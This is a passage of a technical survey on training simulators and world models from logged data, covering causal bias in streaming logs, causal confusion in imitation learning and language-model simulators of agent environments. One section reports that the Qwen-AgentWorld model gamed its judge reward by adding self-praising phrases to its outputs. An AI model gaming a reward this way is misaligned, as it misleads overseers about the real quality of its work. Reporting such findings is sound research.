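The real data came from Puffer, a Stanford University service that streams live television and randomly assigns viewers to ABR rules. The preprint *CausalSim* (2022) describes 56 million chunk downloads from 230,000 sessions under five rules. The researchers trained simulators without one rule's logs, then tested how well the simulators predicted what happened to viewers assigned to that rule. No viewer watched the same session under two rules, so the test compares whole groups. The researchers also tested the simulators on synthetic data, where the correct answer is known for every session.

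CausalSim was compared with an expert-designed simulator, which replays the recorded speeds, and a supervised model, which learned the player's response from the log but also took the logged speed as an input. The supervised model therefore still used speeds that the old rule had helped to produce when it simulated a new rule. Its failure is evidence about replay more than about the exaggerated effect in the worked example.

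On average, CausalSim's errors were 53% smaller than the expert-designed simulator's and 61% smaller than the supervised model's. So the supervised model seems to have been somewhat less accurate than hand-written equations, despite its millions of training examples.

Alomar and colleagues also tested CausalSim's predictions on real viewers. According to the AI research website AIhub, CausalSim predicted that a new variant of an ABR rule would have a stall rate nearly 1.4 times lower than a well-established competitor's, at the same picture quality. The expert-designed simulator predicted a stall rate nearly 1.3 times higher. The real streams confirmed CausalSim's prediction. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of errors because the two simulators' predictions favoured opposite choices.

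### What ordinary logs lack

The correction fails for most companies' logs, which come from a single rule or from rules introduced at different times or in different places. Suppose the cautious rule had run in a region where 60% of connections were poor, compared with 50% elsewhere. Matching the averages would give $z = 0.62$, which implies that low quality slows downloads by 38%. Random assignment prevents this, but the rules also have to differ, because with two identical rules the averages match for every $z$.

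CausalSim also assumes that a rule's choices don't change the hidden conditions. This is reasonable if one viewer's stream is a small part of the traffic. It may not hold on a mobile network like the one in *CellTwin*, where those choices can change how much capacity the player gets later.

A log can contain many examples of every action and still not show what each action causes. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) proves this with a coin toss that the controller sees but the log omits. The controller always chooses the action that matches the coin. The outcome copies the action in one system and the coin in another. Both systems produce the same log, with each action taken half the time and an outcome that always matches it, so no training method can tell them apart from this log alone. But if somebody sets the action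 to 1 by hand, the outcome is always 1 in the first system and is 1 only half the time in the second.

A small experiment may be enough if the large log can't be randomised. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, study records of people using language models, where the factors that lead someone to pick a model can also affect how they judge its answers. They prove that a fair comparison needs only a small randomised experiment and a simulator that reruns each model on stored requests. The large log only makes the estimate more precise. How much it helped depended on the size of the experiment and on how closely the log's patterns matched the quantity of interest, and none of their six kinds of estimator was best in every case.

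*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) replaces randomisation with *proxy variables*, recorded quantities that carry information about the hidden cause. The method assumes that the proxies vary enough with the hidden cause to recover its effect. AIhub reports that the creators of CausalSim also want to extend it to systems without a randomised trial.

### A brake light mistaken for a reason to brake

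*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a related fault in copied controllers. A network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A driver who is braking now is usually still braking a moment later, so the light is an excellent predictor of the driver's next action. The network can get a low loss by braking whenever the light is on, without learning to respond to pedestrians. On the road, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network may never start braking. It drives better with the dashboard covered, even though it then has less information.

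The researchers reproduced this by adding the previous action to the inputs in several standard tasks, including Hopper and the video game *Pong*. All the copies had almost no error on held-out recordings. The copies given the previous action either needed many more recordings to perform well or failed completely. In *Pong*, they had a lower validation loss than the other copies but scored worse when they played.

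The same pattern appears in an earlier driving study by Wang and colleagues. A network given the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better than one without it. When the networks drove, the one given the path covered 54% of the distance the other did, with about twice as many collisions and human interventions. The collision counts varied widely between tests, but distance and interventions also favoured the network without the path.

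To find the real causes, de Haan and colleagues trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs. They then either let the network act using different subsets and compared the rewards, or asked the expert what to do in states where the subsets led to different actions. Both methods provide evidence that the recordings lack. The second method needed far fewer questions than DAgger, because the expert's answers only had to show which inputs matter.

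Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a version of the fault in a driving simulator, although they had not deliberately added a misleading input. Their network received a camera image and the car's speed. In the recordings, a stationary car is nearly always still stationary a moment later, so the network learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. The car it drove stopped too often and had trouble starting again.

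Codevilla and colleagues trained networks on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving. As the amount of data increased, a larger share of test drives failed because the car stayed still, and most of the best results came from networks trained on only 10 hours. They attribute this to a lack of variety, since the additional hours mostly repeated common situations.

Training the network to also predict speed from the image made it rely less on the speed input. In a new town with new weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. In regular traffic the rate barely changed, from 54% to 56%, and some cars still failed to restart.

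Later work calls the tendency to repeat the last action the "copycat problem". *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses it using only recordings. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (2025) considers hidden disturbances that affect several of the expert's actions in a row. Its method uses states from before a disturbance began, which influence the present state but are unrelated to the disturbance. The older thermometer reading corrected the effect of sensor noise in the same way.

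### Comparing two actions from the same state

A system model can also learn the controller's habits and ignore the action it receives, as ENVI's network could have done with the steering. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by changing the action while keeping the state fixed. In four simulated tasks, the models' predictions changed less in response to the action where the expert's behaviour was most predictable. In the block-pushing task, for example, the expert usually moves towards the block, and a model trained on its runs performed poorly when the new task was to avoid the block. As Nam and colleagues note, a weaker response isn't always an error, but it is consistent with the models having learned the expert's habits.

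In a simulated system, engineers can run two actions from the same starting point. In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) save the simulator's complete state, including its random numbers, and run it once with the action and once with a reference action, which is usually to do nothing. Any difference between the two runs is the effect of the action. They add a loss for predicting this difference, so a model can no longer do well by learning what usually happens.

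On natural sequences of actions, the new loss reduced the error in the predicted physical effect by 13.5% compared with a model trained on the same runs as separate examples. The extra data alone therefore can't explain the improvement. Training with the new loss from the start made the model less accurate at ordinary prediction, but fine-tuning an existing model with it did not.

*OnlineWM* (2026) also contrasts different actions from the same state, and collects new simulator runs where the model is weakest. Both methods need a simulator that can return to an earlier state. This isn't possible on the real internet, where a download can't be repeated at a different quality under exactly the same network conditions.

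*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) does not require paired runs. It takes the recorded outcome and adds the difference between the model's predictions for the new action and the old one. If a boat drifted in an unseen current, the recorded outcome already includes the drift, so the model only has to predict the effect of changing the heading.

This works best when the action and the hidden disturbance add, but in the streaming example they multiply. Even with the correct average speeds of 5.4 and 6.0, the method would predict $1.8 + 0.6 = 2.4$ at high quality for a poor connection logged at 1.8, compared with a true speed of 2.0. With the biased averages of 2.52 and 9.20, it would predict 8.48. The method preserves the hidden conditions of each event, but it still requires an unbiased estimate of the action's effect.

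### Simulated users who inherit the old agent's mistakes

Companies also train language models on conversation logs to simulate customers, so they can test a new chatbot without exposing real people to it. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) shows how a common training method makes the simulated customer reflect the behaviour of the old chatbot in the logs. An automatic annotator reads each finished conversation and attaches a label, such as "ends up frustrated". The simulator learns to produce the customer's messages from that label. If the old chatbot's bad answers caused the frustration, a customer simulated with that label will be frustrated even when a new chatbot answers perfectly.

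In the paper's numerical example, a shopping assistant recommends one of two items. Customers buy the first 80% of the time and the second 20%. The old assistant recommended each equally often, so half the logged conversations are labelled "bought". A new assistant always recommends the first item and would make a sale 80% of the time. A simulator that draws its labels from the log still gives a 50% sale rate, so it shows no improvement.

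Tennenholtz and colleagues propose three remedies. The first is to limit the label to what was true before the conversation, such as the customer's patience. The second is to have the simulator update the customer's mood at each turn, using only the conversation so far. The third is to give the simulator a description of the chatbot under test, so that it learns how customers respond to different kinds of chatbot.

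The simulators were trained on conversations with nine shopping assistants and tested on four others. Real customers talking to one very terse assistant wrote 11.7 words per turn and were negative 11.9% of the time.

| Simulator | Words per turn | Negative sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Real customers | 11.7 | 11.9% |
| Label from the finished conversation | 25.4 | 26.8% |
| Same label, with a description of the assistant | 13.2 | 16.4% |
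| Mood updated at each turn | 14.1 | 18.2% |
| Updated mood and description | 11.8 | 12.2% |

Either remedy removed most of the error in message length, and using both brought it close to that of real customers. Updating the mood requires no knowledge of the new assistant, which is useful when a company can't see the assistant's instructions.

Prompting a language model to play the participants in an experiment can create a similar bias even without logs. Changing the treatment described in the prompt can also change the kind of person the model simulates. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) detects this with a *negative control*, an outcome that the treatment could not have affected. If that outcome changes too, the simulated groups already differed before the treatment. Specifying more of each person's characteristics can reduce the bias but may not eliminate it.

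The same check would work on a streaming log. A chunk's quality cannot affect the speed of the previous download. If low-quality chunks still tend to follow slow downloads, the log mixes the effect of quality with the controller's reasons for choosing it.

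## Language models trained to simulate software and text environments

Developers also clone the software that AI agents use. An agent needs thousands of attempts to learn to use a web shop or a command line, and the real system may be slow, belong to another company, or have no way to undo a purchase or a deletion. A language model trained on records of earlier agents using the system can simulate it instead. The model takes the history and the latest action as input and predicts what the software would return.

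Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *From Word to World*, using five environments where both actions and responses are text. Here the agent is the controller and the language model is the system model.

### From a log to a simulator

The records for four of the environments came from runs of up to 50 turns with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent, and those for the fifth came from a public dataset. The researchers kept GPT-4o's failed runs as well as its successful ones, which is useful because a log of flawless runs would never show what an environment rejects. For example, in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the command "pick up pillow 1" returns "Nothing happens", because the command must also name the place to take the pillow from.

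The researchers then fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which means that they continued training ready-made models on the new records. The loss is the usual negative log-likelihood, applied to one piece of text at a time. If the response to action $a_n$ after history $h_n$ consists of the tokens (words or parts of words) $w_{n,1}, w_{n,2}, \ldots$, the loss over $N$ responses is

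$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i} \ln p_\theta\left(w_{n,i} \mid h_n, a_n, w_{n,1}, \ldots, w_{n,i-1}\right) .$$

The history always comes from the log, so this is a one-step loss. The model also learns to predict whether an action has completed the task.

An agent in ALFWorld can't see inside a closed drawer, so the history may not include the contents that the simulator must describe when the agent opens the drawer. For ALFWorld and SciWorld, Li and colleagues therefore gave the simulator a full description of the starting state, which the agent did not see. In the other environments, the simulator had to infer or invent whatever was missing from the history.

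The last two columns of the table show the percentage of responses that exactly matched the real one. The prompted models are large commercial models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, that were given instructions and up to three examples but were not trained on the records. The fine-tuned model is Qwen2.5-7B.

| Environment | What the agent does | Records | Best prompted model (%) | Fine-tuned model (%) |
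|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household chores | 40,000 runs | 77.0 | 99.9 |
| SciWorld | Simple laboratory experiments | 40,000 runs | 73.1 | 98.6 |
| TextWorld | Text adventures with keys and doors | 40,000 runs | 49.1 | 70.6 |
| WebShop | Finding and buying a product | 70,000 runs | 66.1 | 79.1 |
| StableToolBench | Single requests to online services | 160,000 requests | 0.0 | 48.9 |

The TextWorld figure understates the simulator's quality because the game can describe the same room in different words. Some errors in StableToolBench are more serious. When the agent requested the codes of Japanese banks, the simulator returned a correctly formatted list of made-up banks.

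### Where accuracy levels off

In the three structured environments (ALFWorld, SciWorld and TextWorld), which have fixed rules and a limited number of states, accuracy rose quickly with more data and levelled off at about 20,000 runs. In WebShop, accuracy kept rising up to about 70,000 runs, which is all the researchers collected, so it may not have levelled off there. In StableToolBench, it was still rising at 160,000 requests.

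Model size followed the same pattern. Among Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was large enough to learn most of the structured environments' behaviour, while larger models kept improving on WebShop and StableToolBench. With only 1,000 runs per environment, training one model on several environments together also helped, except on StableToolBench.

In ALFWorld, agents succeeded about as often in the simulator as in the real game, even when the rooms had new layouts or were of a new type. The description of the starting state probably helps, since it lists what each new room contains.

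### Replaying simulated actions in the real environment

To test rollouts, Li and colleagues let an agent attempt each task in the simulator, with every simulated response becoming part of the history. They then sent the same actions, in the same order, to the real environment and checked whether they completed the task there. The *consistency ratio* compares the result with the agent's ordinary performance:

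$$\text{consistency ratio} = \frac{\text{success rate on replay}}{\text{success rate when the agent works in the real environment}} .$$

Across seven agents, the Qwen simulator's ratio was 96% in ALFWorld, 91% in SciWorld, 92% in TextWorld and 67% in WebShop. The Llama simulator's ratios, in the same order, were 98%, 89%, 88% and 76%. StableToolBench has no runs to replay because each request is independent.

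One-step accuracy predicted these results poorly. TextWorld had lower accuracy than WebShop but a much higher consistency ratio, because rewording a kitchen's description does no harm, while leaving out a product can make the task impossible. Many errors in SciWorld must also have been harmless, because if every wrong response ruined a run, an accuracy of 98.6% would leave only 49% of 50-turn runs intact.

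The main problem with the simulated web shop was that agents could not find the right product. On average they succeeded in 30.2% of tasks in the real shop, 21.8% in the simulated one and 20.1% on replay. Success in the simulator therefore mostly carried over to the real shop, but agents succeeded less often in the simulator. Search results depend on a large catalogue, and the simulator was trained only on the parts of it that appear in the log. When Li and colleagues started the rollouts from real search results, GPT-4o's consistency ratio rose from 56% to nearly 100%. Real results give the simulator fresh information about the real system, like a new thermometer reading in the heated room, but using them requires access to the real search engine.

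One-step predictions can be useful even where long rollouts are unreliable. In WebShop, a purchase ends the task, so Li and colleagues let agents work in the real shop and use the simulator only to check the outcome before buying. If the simulator predicted failure, the agent kept looking. With at most two checks per task, all seven agents improved, by 1.0 to 15.6 percentage points. Allowing up to 50 checks helped GPT-4o further but reduced the gain for three of the others. Li and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to distribution shift, because a history full of rejected purchases differs from the training data.

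The replay test can also miss errors. Its score counts only completed tasks, so it may miss a simulator's wrong rejection of a valid action if the agent finds another way to complete the task. The ratio also compares only totals, so an agent that solves tasks 1 to 50 in the real environment and tasks 51 to 100 on replay has a ratio of 100%, although the two results disagree on all 100 tasks.

### An agent unlike the one in the log

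All the multi-step records came from GPT-4o, so they cover the situations that GPT-4o tends to reach. Li and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that the weaker GPT-4o-mini often had a consistency ratio below 70%, while stronger agents reliably exceeded 90%. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's ratios as percentages.

| Simulator | ALFWorld | SciWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
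| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 70 | 71 | 16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 127 | 65 | 59 | 0 |

The ratio is below 70% in four of the eight cases, but there is no drop in ALFWorld. Some of these figures are based on very few successes. In WebShop, GPT-4o-mini completed about 6% of the tasks in the real shop, or roughly 12 of 200. The stronger agents' ratios were also below 90% in WebShop. With the Qwen simulator, they were 58% for GPT-4.1, 61% for GPT-5 and 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

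TextWorld gives clearer evidence, because nearly every agent can win the real game. GPT-4o-mini won 97% of real games and 100% of simulated ones, but only 69% when its actions from the simulated games were replayed in the real ones. In almost a third of the games, the simulator reported a win for actions that do not win the real game. Gemini 2.5 Flash won every real game but only 76% on replay. Even a strong agent can therefore reach situations the log doesn't cover, just by playing differently from the logged games.

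Mixing records from several agents should widen the training data's coverage. For SciWorld, Li and colleagues compared a simulator trained on 4,000 runs by GPT-4o with one trained on 1,000 runs each by GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. They tested each simulator with these four agents and with four others that had supplied no records.

The ratio for GPT-4o-mini, one of the four new agents, rose the most, from 49% to 81%. The other agents' ratios rose only slightly or fell. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 92% to 82%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 87% to 75% even though the new log included its own runs. The average ratio for the agents in the mix fell from 81% to 79%.

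The reported average for the four new agents rose from 83% to 91%, but this is an average of four ratios, so GPT-4o-mini has the same weight as each of the others despite its few successes. The four agents' average success rate on replay hardly changed, from 33.3% to 33.7%. If we divide the averages instead, as the main results do, the ratio rises only from 90% to 91%. Mixed records thus helped the agent for which the original log worked worst, but the experiment doesn't show a general improvement. The experiment also kept the total at 4,000 runs, so each new agent's records replaced some of GPT-4o's.

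Later developers have still followed the advice to vary the agents. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (Deshpande, 2026) trained simulators on 239,403 records produced with twelve different models.

### Correct replies with the wrong state behind them

When an agent acts on software, it sees only the reply, but the action may also have changed files or database entries that the reply doesn't mention. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models predict these hidden changes. The benchmark has 400 actions in 167 small software systems, such as one that manages investment funds. For each action, the model receives the system's complete current state and the code that the action runs. It must predict both the reply and every change to the state. Running the code gives the correct answer.

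Liu and colleagues tested seven leading models without extended reasoning. When an action changed nothing, the models predicted the resulting state correctly in 99% to 100% of cases. When it changed something, they were right in only 10% to 23% of cases. Accuracy ranged from 36% to 72% with a single change, and no model exceeded 4% with five changes. They call this drop in accuracy the *state-change cliff*.

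Overall accuracy was between 32.5% and 42.3%. A program that always predicted no change, as the room model did, would score 25%, because a quarter of the actions in the benchmark change nothing.

The drop is steep partly because the scoring counts the whole state as wrong if one entry differs. Some entries are times read from a clock when the code runs, which no model could predict from the information given. Several models did better on actions with seven changes than on those with five, because many of the seven-change actions repeat one simple change.

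The models often gave the correct reply even when they got the new state wrong. For four of the models, when an action made at least three changes and the model got the new state wrong, its reply still matched exactly in 50% to 64% of cases. An agent would not notice the error until a later action depended on the missing change. A simulator trained only on replies has the same problem, because the log may not show the effect of an action until many turns later.

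Fine-tuning helped somewhat. A model with 4 billion parameters, trained on 6,230 examples deliberately balanced across failed, unchanged, simple and complex cases, reached 45.3%, slightly above the best of the large models. An earlier version trained on about 5,000 examples reached 35.0%, and adding written reasoning to its training examples lowered this to 30.3%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the mix of examples matters more than their number. Even the balanced model scored close to zero on most actions with five or more changes.

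All these tests give the model the true state before each action, so they measure one-step errors. In a rollout, the error from a missed change would remain in the simulated state and affect later predictions.

### Consistent with itself, false to the real environment

In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) show what can happen when such an error carries through a whole run. They used language models as simulators without fine-tuning. In the first version, direct prompting, the model received a description of the environment and the history so far. The table gives success rates, in per cent, on 100 ALFWorld tasks and 40 SciWorld tasks.

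| Environment | Simulator | Agent in the real environment | Agent in the simulator | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Direct prompting | 93 | 97 | 3 |
| ALFWorld | Trace2Env | 93 | 88 | 85 |
| SciWorld | Direct prompting | 85 | 92.5 | 45 |
| SciWorld | Trace2Env | 85 | 87.5 | 60 |

With direct prompting, the agent completed 97% of the ALFWorld tasks in the simulator, but only 3% of its action sequences worked in the real game. In one run, the agent tried to place a tissue box with a "put" command. The real game does not support that command, so the agent would have kept the box, but the simulator reported that the agent had placed it. Every later response was consistent with this false event, and the task succeeded in the simulator.

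A single mistake puts the simulation in a state that the real game never reached, and the simulation can continue from there without any visible fault, unlike a pendulum or video simulator, where errors grow. A discriminator that judged only the plausibility of responses might miss the mistake. An agent trained in this simulator could also learn to rely on a command that does not exist.

Long and colleagues' own system, Trace2Env, is for cases where the original software is no longer available but records of its use are. It first turns the records into a reference work called a worldbook, which lists the possible actions and state variables, keeps recorded examples and states rules inferred from them. For ALFWorld it used 40 successful runs. During a simulation, it works as follows:

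1. A language model receives the agent's action and looks up relevant parts of the worldbook, the current state and the history.
2. It proposes a reply and a list of changes to the state.
3. A separate program checks the changes against the worldbook's rules and constraints.
4. If they pass, the program stores the new state for later turns and sends the reply to the agent.

Trace2Env rejected the "put" command, and its later replies helped the agent find the valid "move" command. The agent succeeded less often in Trace2Env's simulation than in one produced by direct prompting, because Trace2Env allowed fewer impossible actions, but most of its simulated successes also worked when replayed in ALFWorld. SciWorld was harder, with 87.5% success in the simulator and 60% on replay.

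Trace2Env had recorded runs that direct prompting lacked, so the replay results do not show how much of the improvement came from storing the state separately. Long and colleagues measured the effects of the records and the stored state separately in one-step tests on seven other environments. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the simulator, direct prompting scored 69.5 out of 100. Storing and checking the state raised the score to 70.8, adding the worldbook to the prompt raised it to 74.4, and the full system scored 75.9. Most of the one-step gain therefore came from the records.

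Fine-tuned simulators can also produce false successes, as happened in GPT-4o-mini's TextWorld games. But Li and colleagues' fine-tuned models avoided the near-total failure of direct prompting in ALFWorld, probably in part because their training data included many rejected commands.

### What developers add to cloning

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses cloning for only part of the training. The Qwen Team, at the Chinese company Alibaba, built two simulators, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters. Both cover seven kinds of environment: tool calls, web search, command-line terminals, software engineering, Android phones, websites and desktop computers. The team collected more than 10 million records and trained the models in three stages.

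**Continued pre-training** is behavioural cloning on a large scale. The model learns to predict recorded responses, along with texts on subjects such as law, medicine and finance that supply facts a simulated system may need. Many responses repeat the action, so the loss leaves out 95% of the text in the most repetitive ones. The model still receives these responses as part of the history.

**Supervised fine-tuning** teaches the model to reason in writing before it predicts a response. A general reasoning model made three attempts at each of 10,250 examples, and a judge model chose the best. The team kept 7,094 examples whose best attempt was good enough.

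Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for good predictions, using one step from each of about 92,000 records. A judge model scores every predicted response for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. For some examples, a program also checks whether the prediction is correct. Cloning penalises any response that differs from the record, even if the only difference is an equally valid process number, but the judge's instructions allow for unpredictable details.

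The model learned to exploit the reward by adding phrases to its responses that praised their correctness, which raised the judge's score without improving the simulation. The team countered this with the program-based checks and stricter instructions for the judge. They also tried a reward based on asking a judge whether a response could have come from a real environment, similar to the discriminator in adversarial imitation. Training with that reward barely converged, because the judge often rejected responses almost identical to the real ones.

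The team tested the models on AgentWorldBench, where a judge compares each of 2,170 predicted responses with the real one. The full training raised the smaller model's average score from 47.7 to 56.4 out of 100, and the larger model's from 54.7 to 58.7. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had no such training, scored 58.3. Web search was the hardest to predict, and every model scored below 38 on it.

These results compare finished models with their starting points, so they do not show how much each stage contributed. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, the team also applied it to a 35-billion-parameter model that had not gone through the first two stages, using only terminal records.

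| Environment | Before | After reinforcement learning on terminal records | Full three-stage model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 32.8 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
| Software engineering | 52.0 | 63.5 | 65.6 |
| Web search | 20.2 | 32.0 | 36.7 |
| Tool calls | 53.5 | 58.5 | 64.8 |

Reinforcement learning improved predictions even in the three environments that supplied no records. The Qwen team attributes this to general knowledge of how environments respond to actions. Part of the gain may have come from the model first learning what kind of answer the judge scored highly, since improvements in the other environments appeared within the first ten training steps, which is very early to have learned much about web search from terminal records. The last column doesn't isolate the effect of the earlier stages, because the full model also had reinforcement learning on all seven kinds of environment.

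### Reinforcement learning and long rollouts

The model received the real history before every prediction, both during reinforcement learning and when tested on AgentWorldBench. *Qwen-AgentWorld* therefore shows that reinforcement learning can reduce one-step errors, but not that it reduces errors in long rollouts. Unlike Data as Demonstrator and Self Forcing, its training did not use histories containing the model's own predictions. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) also rewards only the next step, giving one point if the predicted state is close enough to the real one. Its method is meant to prepare the agent itself for later training, so it does not produce a separate simulator.

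The Qwen team has indirect evidence about longer runs. They trained an agent in 4,000 simulated environments, for up to 50 turns per task, and then tested it on two benchmarks that the simulator had not trained on. The agent's scores rose from 65.4 to 69.7 on one and from 47.9 to 55.0 on the other. With an ordinary Qwen model as the simulator, the scores after training were 66.7 and 47.8. The trained simulator was clearly more useful, but the two simulators are different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

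An agent can also learn from a simulator that is wrong about the world. In another experiment, the simulator acted as a search engine for invented worlds, with made-up facts on every page. An agent trained there improved from 34.0 to 50.3 on a test of real web searches, compared with 45.6 for one trained with a live search engine. The simulator left details out of its search results by design, so the agent learned to open pages and read them in full. An agent's improvement is therefore weak evidence that a simulator's long rollouts match reality.

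Deshpande measured the decline within runs more directly, using simulators trained by supervised learning alone. Automatic checks compared the simulated state with what it should have been. An ordinary language model passed 96.1% of these checks in the first five turns and 89.4% after turn 25. A diffusion language model, which can fill in the parts of a response in any order, fell from 96.8% to 91.7%. For both models, the share of failed checks after turn 25 was more than two and a half times the share in the first five turns.

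*Beyond State Consistency* (2026) tests reinforcement learning directly in WebShop and TextWorld. It starts from a cloned simulator, Li and colleagues' fine-tuned Qwen model, trains it further with reinforcement learning, and replays the actions from both versions in the real environment. A control version receives the same reinforcement learning but with a reward for matching the words of the real response, which helps separate the effect of the reward from that of extra training. The study also measures the share of tasks solved in the real environment that remain solved on replay, so a success on one task cannot offset a failure on another.
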